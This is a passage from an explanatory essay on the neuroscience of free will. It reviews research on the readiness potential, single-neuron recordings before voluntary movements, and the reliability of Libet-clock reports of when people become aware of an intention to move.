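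More recent work has mostly supported the accumulator model. Technology Networks' *How the Brain Initiates Spontaneous Actions* describes how Gavenas, Maoz and Schurger simulated spontaneous activity in simple neural networks to find out where slow ramping comes from. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) report in *Probing for intentions* that the simulation can account for activity before movements both in single neurons and in whole networks. They also found that stochastic accumulation best explained what their participants noticed about preparing to move. Much of this support comes from Schurger and his collaborators, so independent tests would be more informative than further fits from the same group.

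The RP may also combine several processes. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, varied how well 36 participants could predict the sound that followed a button press, and concluded that the RP partly reflects what people expect their action to cause. Kong, Barlerin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, had 25 participants watch a Libet clock in virtual reality. When participants attended to the time of their decision, the early part of the RP was larger, and when they attended to the press, the late part was steeper. This complicates the classic reading of the RP as a command to move. Libet's W series also asked people to attend to the time of their decision, so some of the early activity may have come from watching for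 the urge.

None of these findings rules out the linear ballistic model, and Bogler and colleagues are right that the evidence does not yet settle whether the moment of pressing is fixed at the start of the trial or only when activity reaches the threshold. But the start of the RP has no special role in either accumulator model, and the original early-decision account, which places the decision there, has lost most of its support.

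### Choices that matter

All of these models concern movements that people make for no particular reason. Pressing a key now is no better than pressing it a second later, so something arbitrary has to determine when they press it. When one option is better than another, the reasons for choosing it could determine the choice instead, so accumulated noise might not be needed and there might be no RP.

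Maoz and colleagues tested this with 18 participants, who had first rated a list of charitable causes. In each trial, two non-profit organisations appeared on a screen, and participants pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In the deliberate trials, they chose which organisation would receive $1,000. In the arbitrary trials, both would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. The screens and movements were the same in both kinds of trial, and the researchers occasionally asked memory questions to make sure participants read the names even when the choice made no difference.

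Participants took 2.33 seconds on average over deliberate choices and 0.99 seconds over arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices agreed with their earlier ratings 91% of the time, and their arbitrary choices 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

The usual RP appeared at the electrode on the crown of the head before arbitrary choices, but the researchers found no reliable RP before deliberate ones. Deliberate choices took longer, but that alone did not explain the difference. It remained when the researchers compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, which brought the average times to within a quarter of a second of each other.

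Maoz and colleagues tested for an RP before deliberate choices using Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour an effect over no effect. A value of one favours neither, and a value below about a third counts as moderate evidence of no effect. The first analysis was inconclusive, with values of 0.47 for hard choices and 0.97 for easy ones. With a baseline closer to the movement, the combined value was 0.33. When the researchers looked for a downward slope instead, the values were 0.09 for hard choices and 0.31 for easy ones. Five of the 18 participants still showed a significant slope before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. These results suggest that the RP is either absent or much smaller when the choice matters.

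That still damages the idea that the RP is a command. Participants pressed a key in every trial, so if the RP were the command to press, or even a necessary step towards one, it should have come before every press. By contrast, the later signal specific to the moving hand, which is more closely tied to carrying out the movement, was the same in both conditions.

Maoz and colleagues explain their results with two accumulators. One adds up the value of the options. The other, probably in the supplementary motor area, a region beneath the crown of the head that helps to prepare movements, adds up noise. The value accumulator triggers the movement in deliberate trials, and the noise accumulator triggers it in arbitrary ones. An electrode over the noise accumulator would record a ramp only before arbitrary choices, because in deliberate trials the activity there would be at a random level when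 the value accumulator triggered the movement.

The experiment is a limited guide to Libet's problem because participants responded to names on a screen, so even the arbitrary choices were not fully self-timed, and nobody reported when they became aware of deciding. Maoz and colleagues say they have no positive evidence that consciousness does more in deliberate choices than in arbitrary ones. They also think it likely that other brain activity, unrelated to the RP, comes before deliberate choices. That activity could also be unconscious. But anyone who argues from Libet's key presses to decisions about money, marriage or crime now has to show that the same process occurs in both.

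### If the decision is the threshold crossing

Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 using the word "decision" only for the threshold crossing, because a very similar fluctuation at another time might not have led to a movement. They compared the crossing to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, since a person may still be able to stop the movement for a short time afterwards. They placed the crossing about 150 ms before the button press, when the activity becomes lopsided towards the hand that will move and the pathway from the motor cortex to the muscles abruptly becomes more excitable.

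If so, the motor command comes at the crossing or just after it, and Libet's 350 ms gap is between the apparent start of an averaged brain signal and awareness, not between a command and awareness. This would also explain an oddity in Libet's results. His participants could time a touch on the hand to within about 50 ms, yet on the classic reading they misjudged the timing of their own decisions by several hundred. On the late-decision account, they may not have misjudged it.

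The timing is too close to conclude that awareness comes before the crossing. A crossing 150 ms before the button press is about 100 ms before the muscles become active. Reported awareness of wanting to move (W) comes 200 ms before the muscles in Libet's data, 122 ms before them in the pooled studies and about 100 ms before them in the participants of the 2012 experiment. Differences this small are within the known errors of the clock method. Schurger and colleagues suggest that the crossing and the awareness coincide. Cheron and Cebolla (2026), in *The performance of mind*, accept the accumulator but hold that people become aware of the crossing only after a delay. If they are right, the command comes before awareness, though probably by much less than a third of a second.

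Neither version shows that a conscious intention to press *now* causes the press. If the woman becomes aware of deciding because her brain registers a crossing, the crossing causes her awareness, even if the two are almost simultaneous. A conscious intention to press now could in principle cause a crossing, by strengthening the push or lowering the threshold, but the equation has no separate term for such an intention and fits the data without one. The accumulator model removes Libet's main evidence against conscious initiation but provides no evidence for it.

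It does give the woman's earlier, distal intention a role. Schurger and colleagues suggest that a participant follows the instructions by moving brain activity closer to the threshold, and a fluctuation then carries it across. They compare this with putting a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. The reader intends to drink it and eventually will, but has no reason to reach for it at one moment rather than half a second later. Similarly, the woman's agreement to take part explains why she presses the key at all and why she does so within seconds, while noise explains the exact moment.

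Bogler and colleagues raise another difficulty. If the fluctuations only look random, then earlier events in the brain already fixed when activity would cross the threshold, and the decision may have been early after all. No recording of the RP could settle that. But a cause of a decision is not itself a decision. If it were, every decision would have happened before the person who made it was born, because its causes go back that far. Even if the linear ballistic model is right and the moment of pressing is fixed when the trial begins, the brain sends the command to press only when activity reaches the threshold.

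## Which motor commands come before awareness?

If the command to press a key goes out when brain activity crosses a threshold, that happens at about the moment people say they first felt the urge. Scalp recordings are too blurred to show which came first, because each electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of cells. Electrodes inside the brain can record from single cells, and a few people who had them for medical reasons have taken versions of Libet's test. Their results leave the order uncertain for self-timed movements. The order is much clearer for some other movements, such as the corrections people make while reaching for things.

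### Single cells before a key press

Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition*, studied 12 people with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted fine electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures started. The patients watched a Libet clock, pressed a key whenever they felt the urge, and then showed where the clock hand had been when the urge began. On average, they placed the urge 193 ms before the key press. Their muscles became active about 93 ms before the key registered, so the urge came roughly 100 ms before the movement, much as in other recent studies.

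The electrodes recorded 1,019 units, each a single cell or a small cluster of cells that the researchers could not separate. Of these, 760 were in the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, which includes the supplementary motor area. One cell there increased its firing from 4 to 12 spikes a second, starting about 700 ms before the reported urge. Others fired less as the urge approached. In the last 400 ms before the urge, 17% of the medial frontal units fired at a different rate from their baseline. In the temporal lobe, 8% did, about the same share as in artificial data.

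Fried and colleagues then tested whether this activity was informative before a single key press. The readiness potential (RP) is very hard to use this way. A computer program used the firing of 256 units from the supplementary motor area to classify stretches of recording as coming from either 700 ms before the reported urge or a baseline period that ended 1,500 ms before it. It was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had pooled these units from different patients as though they came from one brain. With 37 units from a single session, the program was right 73% of the time at 500 ms before the urge.

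This is much better evidence than a scalp average that something in the brain changes before the reported urge, but it is not good evidence that the change is a command. Every recording ended in a key press, so Mele's objection applies, and nobody knows how often the same pattern comes and goes while a person sits still. As with the predictions about mice, the program may have picked up slow drift instead of a decision.

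Results from three more patients, who chose which hand to press with as well as when, also give reason to doubt that these cells were sending commands. Some cells responded differently to the two choices, and the population carried information about the hand. But nearly all the units in the supplementary motor area changed their firing whichever hand the patient was going to use. A command has to be specific to one movement, so most of this activity looks more like general preparation.

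The cells do provide a check on W, the reported time of the urge. Fried and colleagues moved each W earlier or later and counted how many cells still changed their activity before it. Shifts of up to 200 ms made little difference, while shifts of several hundred disrupted the result. If the cells' activity is tied to the urge, people's reports are probably not wrong by much more than 200 ms. But the activity may be tied to the movement instead. Its onset correlated almost equally with the reported urge (0.48) and the key press (0.49), and the two events were too close together for the experiment to separate them.

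### A choice the participant had already made

Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, tried to separate them using recordings from the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that helps to plan movements. The two participants, N.S. and E.S., were paralysed in all four limbs and had electrodes implanted for a trial of brain-controlled devices. A cue told them either to shrug a shoulder, which they could still do, or to try to squeeze a hand, which they could not. They chose when to do it and used a clock to report when they felt the urge.

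Activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge, and the rise was visible in single trials. Because the interval between the urge and the movement varied, the researchers could test which of the two the activity was tied to by lining up the trials by each in turn and seeing which gave the sharper rise. In every cell that showed a preference, firing lined up better with the movement. Aflalo and colleagues note that this comparison is not quite fair, because they measured muscle activity directly but had to rely on a clock report for the urge.

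So far this resembles Libet's result, obtained with better equipment. Aflalo and colleagues also traced the early activity back through each trial to find where it came from. They found that the same cells first responded to the cue, when the participant learned which movement to make, rather than just before the urge. The cells then stayed partly active until she made the movement.

They then let N.S. decide, before each cue, whether to take part in that trial. She chose to take part in about 65% of 286 trials, and in those the cells responded to the cue as before. When she opted out, the response was missing or quickly died away. The researchers concluded that the activity resulted from her choice to do the task. They therefore object to calling it "preconscious", because it comes after a conscious choice. They compare it to the muscle control involved in picking up a cup of coffee, where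 the person means to have the coffee and the brain works out the details without the person being aware of them. Cheron and Cebolla make the same point about Libet's participants, who had already agreed to move.

The opt-out experiment is good evidence that this activity carries out an earlier decision, which counts against the view that the brain forms a plan on its own and the person learns of it afterwards. But the earlier decision was a distal intention, like the woman's agreement to press the key, so the experiment leaves open whether N.S. was conscious of an intention to shrug *now* before the command went out. The result also comes from one person.

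In another experiment, N.S. chose freely among three movements and decided when to make each one. The researchers could identify her next movement from her parietal activity at almost the same time as she was making the current one, even when the next was at least 1.9 seconds away. They take this as evidence that her brain had encoded the movement before she was aware of choosing it. But they did not ask her when she chose, because they wanted her to move at a natural pace. Although they had told her to move as soon as she decided, she may sometimes have already had the next movement in mind.

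N.S. had also used her implant to play a virtual piano. Software recognised which finger she was trying to move and played the matching key. Sometimes, she said, "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it". The software could have mistaken a plan for a command, because planning a movement and carrying it out produce similar activity in this part of the parietal cortex. Her experience therefore doesn't show that her brain was issuing commands before she was aware of them. The researchers reproduced the problem with the shoulder recordings, where a standard program detected a shrug before N.S. felt any urge to make one. A program designed around the typical sequence of activity in a trial detected the shrug at about the time she meant to make it, so whether the early activity worked as a command depended on the program.

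### Firing in the motor cortex

The primary motor cortex is the last part of the cortex on the way to the muscles, so activity there should be closer to the command. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, recorded from 96 electrodes in the hand area of the motor cortex of a 27-year-old man who had been paralysed since a neck injury eight years earlier. When a computer detected from his brain activity that he was trying to close his hand, a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to close it.

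This arrangement let the researchers separate intention from movement. With the sleeve switched off, he could intend to close his hand and it would not close. The researchers could also make his hand close when he did not intend it to. He watched a Libet clock and, after each trial, reported the time of his intention, of the movement, or of a tone that the movement triggered. He made each kind of report 50 times in each condition, over 12 sessions.

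In the trials with intention but no movement, awareness and firing in his motor cortex seemed to come together. The average firing began to rise 14 ms after the time at which he reported intending to move. The researchers altered the reported times at random to test how much error the result could tolerate, and put the uncertainty at about 120 ms either way. In Fried's patients, by contrast, cells further from the muscles had changed their firing 700 to 1,500 ms before the reported urge.

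Noel and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Cells in the motor cortex can fire without moving anything, because some patterns of firing cancel out before they reach the muscles. Preparation may use those patterns, and people may become aware of an intention when the activity switches to a pattern that drives the muscles. Noel and colleagues call this speculation, though other recordings are consistent with the idea that activity changes between preparation and movement. Rigotti-Thompson, Nason-Tomaszewski and colleagues, in *Preparatory encoding of diverse features of intended movement in the human motor cortex*, found that activity there differs markedly between the two. If the switch is the command, then command and awareness would be nearly simultaneous, as the late-decision account predicts.

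The evidence for this is fragile. The man consistently misjudged the times of events that the researchers could check, reporting his hand movements about 455 ms too early. Noel and colleagues suggest that his injury, his years of practice with the device or the delay before reporting may be responsible, and they point out that he judged the interval between movement and tone fairly accurately. But the match between firing and intention depends on when he said the intention began, not on the interval between two reports. If he reported his intentions too early by the same amount, he became aware of them almost half a second after the firing started. Libet corrected W in the same way, using his participants' errors in timing a pulse on the hand.

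Other measures from the same motor cortex also changed before the reported intention. The output of the movement-detecting program began to differ between intended and unintended movements much earlier, 1,100 ms before the hand closed. Curves fitted to the firing of individual cells in individual trials put the change an average of 108 ms before the reported intention. In the session analysed cell by cell, the firing of 8 of 66 cells correlated with the reported time of intention, compared with about three expected by chance. A follow-up, *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, added healthy participants wearing scalp electrodes, but they repeated an experiment on the feeling of control over cued movements, not the one on the timing of intentions. So far, the finding that firing and awareness coincide comes from one very unusual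 participant.

Some evidence suggests that awareness may even come first. *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, Maoz's abstract for a talk at the Weizmann Institute of Science, describes a system that reads activity in the human motor cortex in real time while people compete in a task. About 250 ms before a movement, the system could reliably detect that the person had committed to moving, and participants reported that they were already aware of their decision by then. If this holds up, it is the order the everyday account needs. But the abstract does not give the number of participants or explain how they reported their awareness, and it does not rule out that the commitment came earlier than the system could detect it. Participants in a contest may also decide differently from someone pressing a key for no reason.

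The best recordings of self-timed key presses show early activity that is probably preparation, then a motor command close to the time of reported awareness. No study has yet timed the command and the awareness precisely enough to establish which comes first.

### Producing an intention or a movement with electricity

If one part of the brain produces the awareness of an intention and another produces the movement, either could occur without the other. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, observed both cases when they applied small electric currents to the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Three received the current in the parietal cortex and four in the premotor cortex, a region of the frontal lobe that prepares movements.

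Stimulating the right parietal cortex gave patients a strong intention and desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal cortex gave patients an intention to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had actually made the movement, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move their mouths and limbs, but they firmly denied having moved. Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, describes one patient who bent his wrist, fingers and elbow without realising it.

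The premotor cases show that the brain can send the muscles a signal strong enough to bend an arm without the person noticing an intention or the movement. They do not show that voluntary commands work like this, because the surgeon's electrode started the movement. The patients' movements are closer to Hornsby's example of a finger that somebody else moves by wires. The parietal cases show that a felt intention does not require a command, so timing the feeling does not necessarily time the command.

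The study included only seven patients, and none provided both sides of the comparison. Its results also do not mean that intentions are located in the parietal cortex. As the British Psychological Society points out in its account of the study, earlier researchers had produced an urge to move by stimulating the supplementary motor area, in the frontal lobe.

The order is easier to determine in people with damage to the parietal cortex. Aflalo and colleagues describe work by Angela Sirigu and others on such patients, who could still start movements and reported an urge to make them. Healthy people reported feeling the urge about 200 ms before the movement, while the patients reported feeling it at roughly the moment the movement began. A command has to leave the brain before the muscles respond, so if the patients' reports were right, their commands came before their awareness of the urge.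 Aflalo and colleagues suggest that healthy parietal cells give early notice of an upcoming movement, which would let a person cancel it if circumstances had changed. In that case, awareness of an urge to move would normally depend on a forecast of the movement, and people without the forecast would become aware of the urge later.

### Corrections that come before the report

People often change a movement while they are making it. Suppose the woman at her desk reaches for a cup and a colleague slides it a few centimetres to the left. Her hand will curve towards the new position, and her brain must send new commands to move it there. Researchers know exactly when the cup moved and can measure the start of the correction from the path of the hand, so they do not need to guess where a slow drift in voltage begins.

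In Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991), *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, participants reached out to grasp an object that sometimes jumped to a new place just as the hand set off. They had to correct the reach and say "Tah!" as soon as they were aware of the jump. The hand began to adjust about 100 ms after the jump, and the "Tah!" came at about 420 ms. Castiello and Jeannerod (1991), in *Measuring time to awareness*, used the same method with an object that suddenly seemed to grow.

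Some of that 320 ms delay is the time it takes to speak. Saying "Tah!" requires its own motor commands to the lungs, throat and tongue, so participants must have been aware of the jump some time before the sound came out, and the delay overstates how late awareness was. But awareness is still unlikely to have come before the new command to the hand. The hand changed course within about a tenth of a second, so participants would have had to see the jump, become aware of it and send the command in less time than that.

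Another experiment avoids the problem of speaking time, because the participants never became aware of the jump. Melvyn Goodale and colleagues asked people to point at a target and sometimes moved it by several degrees during the quick eye movement that people make towards a target at the start of a reach. Vision is poor during these eye movements, and the participants didn't notice that the target had moved, but their hands still went to the new position. Because they didn't know about the move, they had no conscious intention to change direction, early or late.

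People can also be wrong about what their hand has done over a whole movement. In a 1998 study by Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod, healthy participants drew a line straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid their hand, so they saw only the line, on a screen. In some trials a computer tilted the line to the left or right, and participants had to steer their hand the other way to keep the line straight on the screen. They did this well, but when asked which way their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had strayed and tended to say it had moved more or less straight ahead. They were aware that the line they drew was straight on the screen but largely unaware of the adjustments that kept it straight.

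In all of these cases, the commands came before the participants were aware of the correction, or without any awareness of it. The participants had still consciously set out to grasp the object, touch the target or draw the line, and the corrections served that aim. People don't need a separate intention for each adjustment to the hand's path. The findings would conflict with the everyday account of action only if it required awareness of every command, a standard that even picking up a cup would almost never meet. The corrections do rule out the idea that consciousness has to approve each new command before the brain sends it.

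### Movements that people do not notice making

People make corrections as part of an action they know about, but they also scratch, shift their feet and drum their fingers without noticing. Triggiani and colleagues describe a 1990 study of such movements by the psychologists Ingrid Keller and Heinz Heckhausen. Eight people counted backwards in threes from 3,521, a tedious task that takes a good deal of attention. The experimenters watched for small movements, such as a bent wrist or a moving finger, and recorded whether the participants said they had been aware of them.

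A readiness potential (RP) preceded the movements that participants had not noticed. It was smaller on average than the RP before deliberate movements in a replication of Libet's task, but it began about as long before the movement. For the deliberate movements, the reported urge came 267 ms after the RP began. Participants reported no urge for the unnoticed movements, so there was no such interval to measure.

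The RP before the unnoticed movements also lacked the usual peak over the supplementary motor area, and Keller and Heckhausen proposed that this area helps to create conscious intentions. But participants' attention also differed between the two conditions. Triggiani and colleagues describe a brain-scanning study in which activity just in front of this area rose when people attended to their intention to move rather than to the movement itself. The missing peak may therefore mean only that people doing mental arithmetic were not watching for an urge to move.

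The RP is not a command, so its appearance here is little evidence of when the command came. The movements are more informative, because a finger bent, so a command went out, yet the participant reported no awareness of wanting to bend it or of having done so. Participants may have briefly noticed some of these movements and forgotten them by the time the experimenters asked, since counting backwards makes it hard to remember anything else. Even so, they had not been told to move and had not agreed to, so these movements, unlike N.S.'s shoulder shrug, did not carry out an earlier conscious choice. Whether such a movement is something the person *did* is a question for the theory of action that no recording can answer.

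## Is the moment of awareness the same as the moment people report?

Researchers can time the start of muscle activity to within a few milliseconds, and with electrodes in the brain they are getting closer to timing the command that drives it. Awareness is harder to time. Almost every estimate relies on people reporting afterwards where a spot was on a clock when they felt the urge to move. An error of 100 ms in those reports mattered little when researchers compared the urge with the start of the readiness potential (RP), a third of a second earlier. But if the brain sends the command at about the time of the reported urge, the same error could reverse their apparent order.

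### Four times for one intention

Triggiani and colleagues separate four times that are easy to confuse. When the woman at her desk presses the key, there is the time her intention to press now begins, the time she becomes conscious of it, the time she later names, and the time at which she names it. All four could be different. Libet's averages for unplanned movements, measured from the start of muscle activity, fill them in like this:

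| | Libet's average | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The intention begins | −550 ms | The start of the averaged RP |
| The person becomes conscious of it | −150 ms | The named time, moved 50 ms later |
| The time the person names | −200 ms | The reported position of the spot |
| The person names it | A few seconds after the movement | The experimental procedure |

Of the figures before the movement, participants reported only −200 ms. The −550 ms figure assumes that an intention begins when the RP does, which the late-decision account denies. The −150 ms figure is Libet's correction of the reported time, based on the error people made in timing a pulse on the hand. Nobody has observed the moment when a person becomes conscious of an intention, and Triggiani and colleagues left it off their timeline because it is unknown.

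Some researchers hold that intentions are conscious by definition, so an intention begins when the person becomes aware of it. On this view, whatever began 550 ms before the movement was not yet an intention.

Han and colleagues describe a clock report as a sum:

reported time = time of the event + delay before awareness + bias

The bias is the net effect of everything else that pushes the report earlier or later. If the event is a touch, the experimenter knows when it happened and can work out the sum of the delay and the bias, but not each one separately. If the event is an intention, all three terms are unknown. A report of −200 ms could come from an intention that began at −300 ms, took 100 ms to become conscious and was reported without bias. The intention could also have begun at −550 ms and become conscious only at −50 ms, with a report 150 ms too early. Or it could have been conscious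 from its start at −280 ms, with a report 80 ms too late. Biases of this size are realistic, as Han and colleagues note that the average error in timing a simple sound has ranged across studies from 166 ms too early to 95 ms too late.

### How the clock report goes wrong

Astronomers met this problem long before psychologists did. In 1796, David Kinnebrook lost his job as an assistant at the Greenwich Royal Observatory because the times he recorded for stars crossing a line in the telescope did not match his supervisor's. Friedrich Bessel later showed that each observer has a characteristic error, whatever their training. A person watching a Libet clock has much the same task of matching a brief event to the position of a moving object.

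In a study by Miller and colleagues that Han and colleagues discuss, participants' average errors in timing a sound ranged from 40 ms too early to 33 ms too late. A single participant's errors also varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 111 ms. Averaging 40 trials would reduce this random error to under 20 ms, but it would not remove a participant's consistent error. When the same participants timed their decisions to press a key, they placed 10 to 15% of those decisions after the key press.

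W also depends on the design of the clock. It moves closer to the movement when the pointer goes faster, and it changes with the number of markings on the dial. William Banks and Eve Isham, in their chapter of the 2010 collection *Conscious Will and Responsibility*, compared a Libet clock with two digital clocks that showed a new two-digit number every 90 ms. Participants placed their decision 138 ms before the button press with the Libet clock, 30 ms before it with the digital clock that counted in order, and 385 ms before it with the one that showed random numbers. The results from the two digital clocks differ by 355 ms, about as much as the famous gap between the RP and W. The experiment was very small, so the exact figures may not hold up, but no feature of the participants' decisions explains a difference that large.

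Instructions have smaller effects. Triggiani and colleagues report that the interval between W and M was 28 ms longer in studies that asked about an "urge" than in those that asked about an "intention", which may mean that the two words refer to different experiences. Libet and two replications also found that participants report a later W if they have just done a series of M reports. After 40 trials of attending to when the finger moved, a person may keep using the movement as a reference point.

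Participants also have to divide their attention between the clock and their own state of mind. Roskies, in another chapter of *Conscious Will and Responsibility*, points out that someone who notices an intention and then turns to the clock may read it too late, because the switch takes time. Attention can also make the report too early, since people tend to perceive an attended event as earlier than an unattended one that happens at the same moment. In *Conscious Intention and Brain Activity* (2001), a debate between Haggard and Libet about the method, Haggard estimated this second effect at 12 to 70 ms and thought that critics had made too much of it. He was right about the 350 ms gap they were debating, since 70 ms is only a fifth of it. But 70 ms is a much larger share of the interval between W and a command sent about 100 ms before the muscles become active.

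Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2006), in *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions*, found that attending to an action goes with larger errors in timing it. Fifteen people pressed a button in a brain scanner, and in some trials they had to report when they had pressed it. On average, they reported the press 35 ms too early. The reports were earliest, and usually least accurate, in the people whose cingulate motor area, which sends signals to the spinal cord, became much more active when they had to time the press. An earlier experiment on W, the reported time of the intention to move, showed a similar pattern in the pre-supplementary motor area, just in front of the supplementary motor area. The more that timing an intention raised activity there, the earlier the person said the intention began.

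Extending that trend to someone with no extra activity gives a W of −120 ms, instead of the −228 ms that participants reported. Lau and colleagues concluded that the method changes what it is supposed to measure. The −120 ms figure is extrapolated from a correlation between people that was not strong. Still, if it is roughly right, people ordinarily become aware of an urge later than Libet thought, which leaves less time for consciousness to start a movement. A slow switch of attention to the clock would bias the reports in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

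### Changing the report after the movement

An event after a movement can't change an experience that came before it. So if researchers can shift the reported time of awareness (W) by doing something after the movement, W must be at least partly a judgment people make afterwards.

The same three researchers tried this in *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution* (2007). They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse from a coil held against the head disturbs activity in the cortex underneath. Participants pressed a button whenever they liked and reported W or M. The researchers aimed the pulse at the pre-supplementary motor area, either as participants pressed or 200 ms later. In half the trials, they pointed the coil away from the head for comparison.

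The real pulse made W, the reported time of the intention, earlier by 9 ms when it came with the press and by 16 ms when it came 200 ms later. It also shifted M, the reported time of the movement, by 14 and 9 ms. These figures come from Triggiani and colleagues, who describe M as moving earlier too, but the original paper has M moving later, so that the reported intention seemed to last longer. Pulses half a second or more after the movement had no such effect, nor did pulses to the primary motor cortex. The original researchers explain the shift with a model in which the brain estimates when an intention began by combining several noisy signals, some of which arise after the movement.

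This is good evidence that the brain has not yet settled on a time for the intention when the finger moves. It is only weak evidence that the awareness itself is constructed after the fact, a possibility Graves, Maniscalco and Lau raise in their chapter of *Conscious Will and Responsibility*. If it were, the awareness could not help anyone cancel a movement. But the pulse moved W by only 16 ms, less than a tenth of the time between W and the movement. We would expect a shift of that size if people had an experience of intending and remembered roughly when it happened, with the memory still open to a little interference.

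Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, produced a much bigger effect by delaying the feedback participants got from their own actions. Participants pressed a button and heard a beep that seemed to mark the press but came 5 to 60 ms later. For every extra millisecond of delay, they reported deciding 0.77 ms later, or about 42 ms over the whole range. In a second experiment, participants watched their own hand on video. When the researchers delayed the picture by 120 ms, the reported time of the decision (W) came 44 ms later.

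Participants often placed their decision at a time when their muscles were already active. The 2009 paper puts the reported decision time (W) after the start of muscle activity at every delay except the shortest, while the later chapter makes the claim only for delays of 40 and 60 ms. A decision made at those reported times would have come too late to cause the movement. Banks and Isham concluded that people mostly infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted, and that any brain event before the movement has at most a small influence on the report.

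The slope would be zero if W simply recorded an earlier experience, and one if participants dated their decisions entirely by the beep. A slope of 0.77 is what we would see if people gave the beep about three-quarters of the weight and something else, such as a memory of the urge, the remaining quarter. Banks and Isham suggest instead that participants adapted to hearing the beep late, and they accept that the slope is not evidence for or against an underlying fixed W.

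Even a slope of one would not rule out an earlier experience. Suppose a man remembers only that his sister phoned shortly before the evening news, and he estimates the time of the call from when the news started. Delaying the news by ten minutes would make his estimate ten minutes later, but it would not change when she phoned. Similarly, the woman at her desk could feel an urge, remember it only vaguely, and use the click of the key to date it.

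In a follow-up experiment, Banks and Isham showed people a video of somebody else's hand pressing a button in front of a Libet clock and asked when the person had decided to press. Only two participants objected that they could not know, and they carried on after the experimenters told them to look for "subtle cues". When the video had no beep, participants put the stranger's decision 220 ms before the press, close to the time people report for their own decisions. So people can give a normal-looking W without access to any intention. That doesn't mean they do the same in their own case. A dentist can tell from a patient's wince when the pain started, and the patient may give the same answer from feeling the pain.

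Other results suggest that W is not entirely inferred. In an experiment by Haggard and Cole that Triggiani and colleagues describe, the participant's movement triggered a tone shortly afterwards. The reported times of the movement and the tone drew closer together, but W did not shift. The results may differ because participants took Banks and Isham's beep for the movement itself, while this tone was plainly an effect of it. Haggard and Cole's result also depended on participants knowing in advance what they would have to report. When they found out only afterwards, they gave roughly the same time for the intention, the movement and the tone, as though they had remembered a single time for the whole episode.

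Haggard and Eimer looked for brain activity that varied with W, the reported time of awareness. In trials where participants reported an early W, averaging 530 ms before the movement, the signal specific to the moving hand began 906 ms before the movement. In trials with a late W, averaging 179 ms before, it began 713 ms before. The start of the ordinary readiness potential (RP) did not vary with W in this way. The relationship between W and the hand-specific signal would suggest that W is not entirely guessed after the event, but Schlegel and colleagues did not find it when they repeated the experiment in 2013.

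The recordings by Noel and colleagues provide a better test, because when their paralysed participant's hand stayed open, he had no movement from which to infer the time of his intention. The time he gave was still close to the rise in firing in his motor cortex, but he made large errors in timing his hand movements, so the match may be luck.

### Having an intention, noticing it and reporting it

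Libet's question rests on the assumption that people register an intention as soon as it becomes conscious. Roskies argues that having a conscious intention and being conscious of having it are two different states. To follow Libet's instructions, a participant needs an intention with a content like "move finger now". To answer his question, the participant must also be conscious of having that intention. The second state is about the first, so it probably comes later, and the reported time, W, is at best the time of the second.

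Her example is driving. A driver consciously steers, accelerates and checks the speed, and intends to do these things. But the driver's attention is on the road, the scenery and the police car at the roadside, and the intentions to steer and accelerate do not stand out in experience. The driver can find them by looking, but this takes effort, unlike noticing a loud noise. Libet's pulse on the hand is much more like the noise, which is another reason to doubt that the error people make in timing it carries over to urges.

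Roskies considers two replies. The first is that a conscious intention is just an intention the person is conscious of having. She answers that we would then hardly ever have conscious intentions, since we seldom think about our intentions while acting. The second is that an intention and the consciousness of it occur at the same moment. She answers that mental processes take time, so anyone who thinks there is no lag has to argue for it.

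Her argument shows that W could be late even if participants reported it perfectly, but not that a conscious intention came earlier. A defender of conscious initiation who relies on her argument needs some independent sign of that intention. Interrupting people, instead of asking them to remember a clock position, may provide one. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, participants who were typing words reported being about to type the next one around a second before they did.

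Differences between people also suggest that the time when someone notices an intention can differ from the time when they form it. Triggiani and colleagues describe a study by Lush and colleagues in which people who were hard to hypnotise put W about 100 ms before the movement, people of medium hypnotisability about 70 ms before, and highly hypnotisable people 20 ms after. Experienced meditators put it about 150 ms before. Highly hypnotisable people presumably don't form their intentions after they move. Lush and colleagues suggest that people differ in how closely their thoughts about their intentions follow the intentions themselves. The interval between forming an intention and moving might also differ between people, and W cannot distinguish these two explanations.

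By the time a participant reports where the spot was, she has had a few seconds to forget or to fill in what she has forgotten. Kühn and Brass found that people can misremember whether they decided at all. Their participants pressed buttons quickly in response to symbols on a screen, and occasionally the colour changed, which meant they should decide whether to go ahead. Afterwards they said whether the change had come early enough for them to decide. Among the presses they said they had decided on, one group was as fast as presses in trials that called for no decision. Some of these people had probably already committed to pressing when the colour changed, and later believed they had chosen to.

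### Is there an exact moment to find?

All these criticisms assume that the woman became conscious of her intention at a definite time and that she reports that time inaccurately. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne rejected that assumption in *Time and the Observer* (1992).

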